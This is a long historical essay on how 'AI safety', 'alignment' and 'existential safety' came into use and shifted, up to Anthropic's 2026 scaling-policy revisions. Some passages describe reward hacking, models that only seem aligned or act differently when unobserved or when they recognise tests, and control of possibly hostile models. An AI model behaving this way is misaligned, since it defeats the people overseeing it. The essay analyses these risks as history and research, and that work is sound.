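Most academics who had heard of AI risk thought it disreputable. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently they dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger told Canada's parliament that he was already worried about human extinction when he took up deep learning around 2012, and hoped the experts had good reasons not to be. He found that hardly any of them had thought about it, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers.

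Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in July 2014, made the subject easier to raise. Bostrom avoided the founding community's slogans and wrote of the "control problem", the difficulty developers would have in getting a superintelligence to serve their interests. He compared it to the difficulty an employer has with employees. Developers could limit what the machine could do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world, or they could shape its goals. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

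Burden and colleagues date the first formal work on existential safety to the 2000s, when writers began to reason about AI with decision theory and Bayesian probability, as AI researchers in general were doing. Computer scientists were therefore already familiar with the idea of a machine that chooses whatever action scores best on a utility function, even if they found the rest of Bostrom's argument strange.

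In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organization led by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a meeting in Puerto Rico, closed to journalists, for academics, company researchers and members of the founding community. The participants produced an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction, so someone who thought Bostrom's book absurd could sign it without embarrassment. An attached research agenda began with unemployment, driverless cars and autonomous weapons, and discussed the possible loss of control over superintelligent machines only near the end. About 8,600 people had signed the letter by the middle of 2016.

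Musk gave the institute $10 million within days of the conference. That July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with some help from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The projects included a research centre under Bostrom, as well as studies of autonomous weapons and AI's effect on jobs.

Open Philanthropy soon became the larger donor. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, had sharply criticized the Singularity Institute in 2012, but in 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. He remained cautious about the institute itself, and the foundation gave most of its money for this work to other organizations. That year it gave MIRI $500,000, while saying that MIRI's research had made limited progress, and gave about $5.6 million to a new Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2017 it promised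 $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and $3.75 million over three years to MIRI.

This sequence broadly fits prediction 6, that a field takes up an idea once respected members are dissatisfied, money is available and advocates have restated the idea in familiar terms. Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, complained that his field built machines to pursue fixed objectives without asking whether people could state those objectives correctly. But deep learning was also advancing quickly. Systems learned to play video games from the screen alone, and in 2016 one beat a leading professional at Go. Some researchers would probably have become interested in what such systems might do wrong even without the book or the grants.

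The money for AI safety also came from people who wanted the original problem solved. In nanotechnology, by contrast, the US government funded ordinary chemistry and had little interest in Drexler's machines. Donors to AI safety would probably resist if the term lost its original meaning entirely, though they also funded plenty of work that broadened it.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published in June 2016, did more than any other paper to establish the subject in machine learning. It dealt with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Three of the six authors worked at Google, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

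| Problem | What the robot might do | Kept from the original argument | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | A machine has no reason to protect anything its goal omits | The claim that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to gather resources |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | A machine can satisfy the wording of a goal and defeat its purpose | The machine that takes over the solar system to enlarge its reward |
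| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone, because it cannot ask about every object | People cannot check everything a machine does | A machine more intelligent than the people who check it |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Some mistakes allow no second attempt | Any conflict of goals, since the robot has the right objective |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor | Good behaviour in tests may not continue afterwards | Deceit, since the robot fails through ignorance |

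The founding community's influence is clearest in the first two problems, where Amodei and colleagues found less existing machine learning research. They credited the idea of a "low impact" agent to Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and described reward hacking as a general form of "wireheading", an older term for a machine seizing control of its own reward. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a large technical literature.

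"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) shows, in its treatment of side effects, how a philosophical worry became a research problem. The simplest remedy is to penalize a robot for changing the room it works in. If s₀ is the state of the room at the start and sᵢ is its state now, the robot loses points in proportion to the distance between them, d(sᵢ, s₀). But the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, though doing nothing can also be harmful, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box.

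Another remedy is to penalize influence, so that the robot doesn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to use the water. Researchers already had a measure of influence called empowerment, the maximum amount of information an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. But it badly misjudges some cases. A button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone, while an agent has maximum empowerment if a bystander writes down its every move. Bostrom had argued that machines would seek power for the sake of almost any final goal. Amodei and colleagues treated power as a quantity that engineers could try to measure and reduce, without making Bostrom's claim about why machines would seek it.

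The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" can arise without an intelligence explosion. Amodei and colleagues instead gave three trends that would make accidents more serious: the growing use of reinforcement learning (training by reward), more complicated environments, and more systems that act without a person's approval. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" about superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. Near the end, next to an entry on the engineers who had formally verified an aircraft collision avoidance system, they listed MIRI and Bostrom's institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and called MIRI's work more philosophical than their own.

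Prediction 7 is that when outsiders retell an argument, its conclusion survives better than the steps behind it. *Concrete Problems* did the reverse. It kept one important step, that designers easily specify the wrong objective, and dropped the conclusion that humanity might die as a result. This doesn't refute the prediction, because some of its authors were hardly outsiders. Paul Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute and was also writing a blog on how to control very capable AI. The paper thanked Karnofsky and a MIRI researcher, Jessica Taylor, for helpful discussions. At least some of its authors could have written the long version and chose a shorter one for this audience. The paper also gave a substantive reason for this choice, that practical work on current systems would probably be useful against both near and distant risks.

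Researchers soon began turning the five problems into tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, presented a set of small games in which an agent moves around a grid. In some of them, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. Two learning algorithms became good at collecting the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score, as expected, because neither had a mechanism for dealing with the difference. The results are therefore little evidence of how likely such failures are in real systems, but engineers could use the games to measure improvements.

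Later writers have cited the 2016 paper alongside both broad and narrow definitions of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite it as evidence that AI safety covers harm from AI in general. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark and lists its five problems, immediately after defining AI safety as a field about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The 2016 paper's term "scalable oversight" has also moved back toward the founding community's concerns. In 2016 it referred mainly to the problem that asking people about every decision takes too long. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it as the study of how to supervise a model that knows more, or can do more, than its supervisor.

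### "AI safety" and "existential safety"

In his newsletter essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger writes that the term "AI safety" came into use around 2015. He sees its broad meaning as a deliberate attempt to make work on existential risk respectable by adding subjects such as "making self-driving cars not crash". He gives *Concrete Problems* as his example and judges the attempt partly successful. He says people later popularized "existential safety" to fight the resulting dilution.

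Krueger gave Amodei and colleagues detailed comments on their paper, and he helped promote the later term. He is therefore well informed about both events, though he also has an interest in how others tell the story. His date is slightly off, because people had used "AI safety" about superintelligence for years before 2015, and Amodei and colleagues treated the name as already common in public discussion. The term's scope changed around 2015.

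His claim about motive is plausible but harder to check. The open letter left out extinction and the later paper set superintelligence aside, which looks like a community adapting to its audience. But if Amodei and colleagues meant what they wrote about precision, they would have written much the same paper without any concern for legitimacy. Engineers who worked on reliable systems also had their own claim to the word "safety", independent of anyone's strategy.

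Krueger and Andrew Critch, a researcher at CHAI, published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* in May 2020. It related 29 areas of AI research to existential risk (CHAI 2020). It also introduced "prepotence", a property short of superintelligence that would probably arrive earlier and could still threaten human existence. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published that November, Critch (2020) argued that "AI safety" should keep its ordinary broad meaning, from driverless cars to superintelligence, and that the extreme case needed its own name. He admitted that a single phrase for both might help build a coalition, but he didn't want people to assume that "AI safety" would always mean the existential kind.

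Critch scored ten research areas for how much they help with existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions, one of the five concrete problems, got 1 out of 10, partly because companies need robust products and will pay for the research anyway. Side effects got 4, fairness in machine learning got 6, and accountability got 8. He reasoned that governments can demand only what seems technically possible, so research on fairness helps show that society can set requirements for AI at all. He also worried more about many AI systems serving many institutions than about one disobedient machine. The new term "existential safety" brought back the founding community's goal, but Critch reached it by an argument Yudkowsky had not made.

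The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) also defines the field broadly, including research on the most probable ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It also includes arguments that the existing lists of technical problems are misguided, provided those arguments concern existential risk.

### The dispute over "alignment"

The term "alignment" had more than one origin. Around 2014 Russell was using "value alignment" to mean matching a machine's utility function to the values of the human race. At the end of that year MIRI began to call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. A MIRI member later explained that the institute had wanted a more neutral term than "Friendly AI", which made the whole problem sound like giving a machine kind values. MIRI and Russell had coordinated on the word but did not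 settle on one meaning.

In a reference article from about 2015, Yudkowsky used "AI alignment" for the whole subject of how to develop advanced AI so that running it has good results in the real world, including questions such as how fast an AI might gain in ability. He objected to "control problem" because it suggested wrestling with a machine already headed in the wrong direction. He also objected to "AI safety", because nobody has a separate theory of bridge safety when making a bridge stand up is already part of designing it.

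Christiano meant something narrower. In April 2018 he proposed that an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when

A is trying to do what H wants it to do.

This definition covers the machine's motives but not its knowledge or skill. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned, because it is trying to do what the operator wants. It would also be aligned if it misunderstood an instruction, or even if it accidentally built another AI that was not aligned. It does not need to know which goals are good, as long as it tries to serve the operator's.

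Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, liked this division between motivation and competence. He thought it isolated the most urgent part of the problem, because a machine that is trying to help will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction.

Wei Dai, a programmer who had taken part in these discussions since the Extropians, objected that the definition moved urgent problems out of "alignment" and into "competence", where they would look less important. An AI could sincerely try to help people and still damage their values. It might give them power faster than their moral judgment could develop, offer them pleasures more addictive than video games, or persuade them of a false moral philosophy while trying to answer their questions. Dai also pointed out that MIRI had used "alignment" earlier and more broadly, as a replacement for "Friendliness", which had included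 working out what people really value. Listeners could now not tell which problem someone meant by calling alignment the most urgent in the world.

Christiano withdrew his remark that the excluded problems were less urgent, and agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most. But he did not accept that the broad sense was the established one. He said that almost every topic people at MIRI studied under the name of alignment also fitted his definition, and that they constantly talked about "pointing" an AI in the right direction. The argument depended partly on which usage came first. Yudkowsky's article was undated, and the main web archive had no copy from before late 2017, so Christiano at first thought it was later than his own usage. He conceded the point when he learned that it was earlier.

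Some years later, people complained that AI companies had corrupted the word "alignment", which they said had once meant preventing AI from killing everyone. Christiano replied that it had never meant that, and that Russell, MIRI and he had all used it more broadly. He blamed the confusion on a community that was bad at defining its terms. He added that Yudkowsky's definition covered anything that improves the results of AI, including work on ethics and much work on making AI more capable. He thought someone who defines a word that broadly can hardly object when other people use it for almost anything.

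The record supports Christiano on the main point, since "alignment" had several meanings within about a year of its adoption. It supports Dai on the narrower question of which meaning came first. Krueger remembers it a little differently, writing in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that people coined the word for the hard technical problem of making an AI that could safely be trusted to act on a person's behalf. But before the word became widespread, he writes, they also used it for the community that studied existential risk and for the task of keeping AI from destroying humanity. If so, both sides could have truthfully reported what they had heard, because the word's everyday use differed from its definition.

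Commercial pressure doesn't explain Christiano's narrow sense of "alignment". He was working at OpenAI by 2018, but he had written about the same problem earlier as "AI control", and changed only the label in 2017 at the suggestion of someone at MIRI. Critch expected the narrow sense to last because it is close to the ordinary meaning of "aligned" when applied to two parties, so newcomers would tend to arrive at it by themselves.

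### Whether the ideas changed or changed the institutions

Some critics of the movement think the founders' ideas stayed largely intact, rather than being diluted, as they spread into institutions that other people had thought neutral. Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism gives great weight to the distant future.

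Ahmed and colleagues studied four channels through which this community maintains itself and passes on its ideas. The first is online community-building, where web forums and career advisers give newcomers arguments and jobs. The second is forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, and the third is research papers. The fourth is prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the community has chosen. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations, so the community continues to influence public debate about AI.

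Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a stronger claim in the same journal issue. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their article as an answer to why AGI became a dominant goal. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the movement's systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps developers evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because people can work out safety procedures for those.

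The evidence best supports the critics' claims about people and money. The founding community's allies paid for much of the early academic work, and many of those involved knew one another well. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Transformer, whose main funder is the same foundation, reports that close personal ties between donors, researchers and companies remain common. Many in the field also publish on their own forums. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not submit to machine learning conferences, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

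The evidence on ideas is more mixed. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety by searching two databases in November 2023 and following citations from 11 influential papers. They sorted the papers by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers (errors and oddities in data). The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which included machines that resist correction or rewrite their own code, both of which had been central topics for the founding community.

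If its ideas had simply taken over AI safety research, the order should have been closer to the reverse. However, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for any paper on AI with a word beginning "robust" in its title, abstract or keywords, which was bound to bring in much ordinary engineering. They also left out the forums where the founding community publishes. Ahmed and colleagues looked mainly at forums, forecasts and prizes, where the original ideas were most likely to have survived. Each study found roughly what one would expect from its choice of material. The two findings are compatible if the original argument survived in places its supporters ran, while peer-reviewed journals and conferences took up mostly the parts that resembled existing engineering.

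Gebru and Torres are partly right about the genealogy, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the Extropians list. But Yudkowsky later stopped wanting rapid development, and Bostrom did not share the Extropians' faith in markets. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative about the people it covers, and it does group those who want to build AGI quickly with those who want to prevent it. Tracing an idea's descent also can't show that a particular researcher shares the prejudices of its earlier proponents.

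*Concrete Problems* is a poor example of evading accountability, because Amodei and colleagues called research on privacy, fairness and misuse urgent. However, they listed these topics only briefly and placed them outside their own subject. A company could therefore later fund "AI safety" in their sense while neglecting discrimination, even if nobody intended that. This contributed to the later divide between AI ethics and AI safety.

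### What "AI safety" should mean

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field should stop drawing this line. They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. In their view, a good concept should explain what the field's typical research projects have in common, and using it should help reduce harm from AI.

They compare three conceptions of AI safety. On the Safety Conception, which they favour, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly to disasters from future systems, and they say it is as old as the phrase "AI safety". The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards, estimates their likelihood and manages them. This would exclude many proposals for regulation, as well as Bostrom's work on the goals of superintelligent machines, which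 does not use engineering methods.

The Safety Conception doesn't cover every ethical question about AI. Whether a company has the right to hold so much power is a question about legitimacy, and a person wronged by an algorithm may deserve an explanation even if giving one prevents no further harm. But the conception would count bias, loss of privacy and economic damage as safety problems on the same terms as a machine that escapes control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers on all these subjects should work together more closely, and that governments consulting experts on AI safety should hear from all of them.

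Their proposal does well on the first standard, since it covers nearly everything that people have called AI safety since 2015. Whether it meets the second is partly an empirical question. A broad name might draw attention to neglected harms, or it might let funders meet their commitments with research that companies would have paid for anyway, which was Critch's worry about robustness. Critch also scored work on fairness and accountability above work on side effects, even though he counted only how much it would help reduce existential risk. If he was right about that, researchers who care only about extinction have a reason to cooperate with people who study present harms, whichever definition the field adopts.

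## Alignment and safety inside AI companies, 2020 to 2026

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave alignment researchers a commercial product to work on. The model produced text and could do many tasks, but it often failed at them when someone simply asked. OpenAI had to fix this before most people would find the model useful. Within a few years, "alignment" commonly meant the training that fixed it. "Safety" increasingly meant the tests and rules that companies applied to a model before releasing it.

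### How alignment became a training method

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it continued whatever text a user gave it. When OpenAI's researchers told it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with similar instructions, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Users got around this by writing text that would most likely continue with the answer they wanted. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger gives the example of a list that pairs English names of fruit with French ones and ends with "Apple", to which GPT-3 would add "Pomme". GPT-3 could already translate, but it did so only when a translation was the most likely next word.

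Much of the remedy came from people who worried about superintelligence. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in a formula. A person compared about 900 pairs of short video clips and chose the better attempt in each. OpenAI later applied this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language models and described the result, InstructGPT, in January 2022.

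The training had three stages. Contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

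P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has a chance of about 88 percent. In the last stage, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher scores. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people have ranked, so OpenAI also penalized the language model for moving too far from its first-stage version. Without the penalty, the model might have produced strange answers that scored well but were useless, an example of the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016.

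Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In their judgment, InstructGPT's training did more to improve the answers than a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI titled its announcement "Aligning language models to follow instructions" and used similar training for ChatGPT later that year.

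This use of the word was reasonable, because Christiano had defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, and a model that follows instructions at least behaves like one. It also made the word respectable. Krueger recalls that technical problems most AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to the field "almost overnight".

### The difference between doing and wanting

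Krueger thinks researchers lost a distinction when they adopted the word "alignment". It had meant getting a model to want to do what people want, but they came to use it for getting a language model to do what people want. A model may fail at this simply because it lacks the skill. More worryingly, it may succeed for the wrong reason. The reward model scores only answers, so a model that is trying to help can get the same score as one that has learned which answers people reward. Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned in 2010 of an AI that only seems benevolent.

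The distinction between what a language model wants and what it does has consequences for behaviour, even if a sceptic could argue that "want" has no clear meaning beyond what the model does. Two models that act alike under supervision may act differently when one of them could gain something by disobeying unnoticed. Developers cannot safely create the most important of those situations to see what happens.

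Krueger calls the question of how anyone could know whether a model is aligned "the assurance problem", and suspects it is much harder than alignment. Developers train a model by trial and error, much as people train dogs with treats, instead of writing its goals into its program, and they cannot easily find out what goals it has learned. He argues that when a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model looks aligned to the people who work there.

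He lists several other confusions. People speak of "solving" alignment, although no model behaves perfectly and nobody knows how aligned is aligned enough. When a tool does what its user intended, they take this as evidence of how an agent would behave when acting on its own, though such an agent might be impossible to stop. They assume that today's methods will work on superintelligence, even though other AIs may build it in a completely different way. They forget that an AI could faithfully serve a company that cares only about profit.

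Krueger observes that all of these confusions make the situation seem better than it is. If he is right, careless retelling is a poor explanation for them, because careless errors should sometimes make the situation seem worse. But he chose the list himself, and the word "alignment" can also alarm people needlessly. Someone who hears that a company has not solved alignment may imagine a murderous machine when the speaker means a chatbot that flatters its users.

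The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf made a different objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She argued that AI developers had been able to "abdicate safety" by treating system requirements as if they were safety requirements. A "system requirement" states what a system should do to satisfy its makers or users, and she put alignment with human values in this category. Safety engineers ask what harm a system could cause even while it meets such a requirement. For example, a driverless car has a system requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn, and a separate safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if that would make another driver brake or swerve too hard.

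Krueger worries mostly that an AI may not really share its developer's aims, while Khlaaf worries mostly that those aims may be harmful. Better training from human ratings would not fully address either concern.

### What researchers published

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) measured how published research changed, using the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A second model then read the 8,374 candidates for safety or ethics more closely, removed those that addressed the concern only as a side note, and assigned each of the rest a topic. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent, and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

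The shares below are Silva's, and the approximate numbers of papers follow from them.

| Topic | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share, 2025 | Papers, 2020 | Papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work | 55.9% | 32.5% | 19 | 417 |
| Attacking, defending, constraining and testing models | 18% | 60% | 6 | 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% | 6 | 8 |
| All safety papers | 100% | 100% | 34 | 1,282 |

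Agent foundations, long MIRI's speciality, is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and keep its goals. Silva writes that it "almost disappeared", which is true of its share of safety papers but not of the number of papers. In 2020, one paper more or less would have changed that share by three percentage points, and Silva marks any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. The figures are better read as showing a large new field growing up beside a very small old one. Silva also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, so the count misses much of what MIRI and the AI companies wrote.

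The topics that rose to 60 percent include alignment training as well as attack and defence. Alignment training accounts for a third of the group's papers over the six years, and many of the others are about red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. Both kinds of work need a model that people can experiment on, and both are useful to a company that sells a chatbot.

Silva also found that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, biological risk, or control (ways of restraining a model that may be hostile). These subjects dominate the public case for AI safety. The missing company reports must explain some of the gap, but at the conferences, at least, most of the growth in "safety" was not in research on catastrophe.

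Safety research also included little work on discrimination. Silva's main concern is racism against Black people, and only eight safety papers mentioned race. Silva acknowledges that the method partly guarantees this result, because it assigns most studies of bias to ethics. But in a check that did not depend on those categories, only three of 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. The others included studies of harm from safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that work badly for speakers of African American English.

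Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, found that researchers who used "alignment" for training on human ratings often did not state what the ratings represented. The study started with 37,260 language-processing abstracts from 2022 to 2025 and used keywords, topic clusters and human readers to select 281 papers about making AI behave in socially desirable ways. Readers then labelled each paper by the behaviour it aimed for. The most frequent label was "underspecified", for abstracts that did not clearly state an aim.

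The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as optimizing a model for people's preferences. Dönmez and Falenska object that a rating shows only which answer someone liked, and that researchers need an argument before calling that preference a human value. Some of the papers may define their aims in the body, and the sample excludes purely technical work on alignment. Still, the result is relevant to Wei Dai's old complaint that the narrow sense of "alignment" hid the question of what people value. Someone has to answer that question before training can begin. In practice, the people who choose the raters and write their instructions answer it, often without saying so.

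### What OpenAI wrote about itself

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts the words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. It groups related forms, so "safe" includes "safety".

| Word | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 2 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Safe | 30 | 27 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 11 | 9 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
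| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

These are raw counts, and the company may have published more text in some years. Comparing two words within one year avoids this problem. In 2022, the year of InstructGPT, "alignment" appeared almost as often as "safe", but by 2024 "safe" appeared about 17 times as often. OpenAI also changed the label on its 2023 essay about planning for AGI from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". On OpenAI's public pages, "alignment" peaked in the year the company introduced the technique, then fell far behind "safety" and "risk" as the audience widened.

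Counting words can miss changes in their meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly in its reinforcement learning sense of the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. By 2023 it usually referred to regulation or the company's terms of use. Wilfley and colleagues also found that the phrases around "safety" changed, from "concrete safety problem" in texts from 2016 to 2018 to "safety incident", "safety security committee" and "safety testing" in later ones. The later phrases reflect an organization with departments and procedures.

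Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and they call this ethics-washing, the use of moral language to improve a reputation without accepting any constraint. Their counts support only part of this. The word "ethics" did not appear at all from 2015 to 2018, so there was little for other words to replace. The count peaked at only seven, in 2024, partly because an announcement mentioned a new compliance officer's former job title, which included the word. But 17 percent of OpenAI's research publications used the word or a relative of it, compared with 4 percent of its web articles, and two of the three publications that used it most had outside co-authors. The company's researchers seem to have adapted to their audience, using the vocabulary of ethics mainly among academics.

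### How a fear became a procedure

AI companies began to publish safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and several governments later required them by law. These frameworks are an example of what Weber called routinization, the change from personal authority to offices and rules.

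Under the original policy, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If the model had one, the company had to strengthen its protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined, intending to define them as it learned more.

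To write such a rule, a company must turn a fear into something an employee can measure. Silva notes that company frameworks have mostly settled on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Discrimination is rarely among the risks that trigger action, though the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere include it in their frameworks.

Loss of control is the hardest of these fears to measure, since the model might be hiding its aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addresses it through a chain of numbered claims. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a model having bad goals in most situations without anyone noticing, is "very unlikely". Four further claims support it, with evidence from earlier models, deliberately harmful training and tests. The company also lists weak points in the argument, including that models may recognize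 tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale. Claude, the company's own AI, also reviewed the assessment.

Much of the founding community's argument survives in this format, including deceptive good behaviour and the possibility of a sudden jump. But while Yudkowsky treated the same fear in 2002 as a reason not to build yet, the *Risk Report* treats it as an objection that the company's staff must answer by showing that the feared outcome is "unlikely", while they continue to build.

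Routine procedures did make some failures visible. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy reproduces a list of lapses from the first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. It also gave employees a way to report breaches. Since 2026 it has published safety goals with deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early.

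Anthropic's written rules have changed more than who holds authority there. In April 2026 the company allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. That October, Anthropic published a prospectus before selling shares to the public. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from it, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders would largely run the company indefinitely through a special share, and could overrule the trust if employees joined them. If he is right, Anthropic's rules constrain its founders much less than nearly everyone else at the company.

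### What became of the commitment to pause

The first version of the policy required Anthropic to pause training if it could not keep up with its own safety rules. In that case, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models," according to the text quoted by PC Gamer. This requirement was the part of the policy closest to the founding community's original fear, because it allowed for the possibility that nobody would know how to make the next model safe.

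Later versions changed when the rule would apply. Version 2.1, of March 2025, divided the threshold for automated AI research into two: the ability to do all of a junior researcher's work, and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Version 2.2, in May, exempted the company from protecting its models at level 3 against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it in the same month that it first put the level 3 protections into effect.

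Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, called it the policy's most significant update yet. They explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined the protections needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of AI ability. The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately lists more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It also sets public safety goals with target dates, but these are not binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

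Readers asked for clarification, and in April version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company is free to pause, so the statement brought back the word "pause" but did not restore the obligation to do so. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the same main parts as version 3.0.

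### The research threshold

One threshold in the new policy concerned AI that speeds up the development of AI, a modern form of Good's intelligence explosion. Anthropic set it at the point where AI compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI's abilities improve, rather than just researchers' productivity. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast.

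METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how Anthropic applied this threshold. In May 2026, it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing.

In August Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

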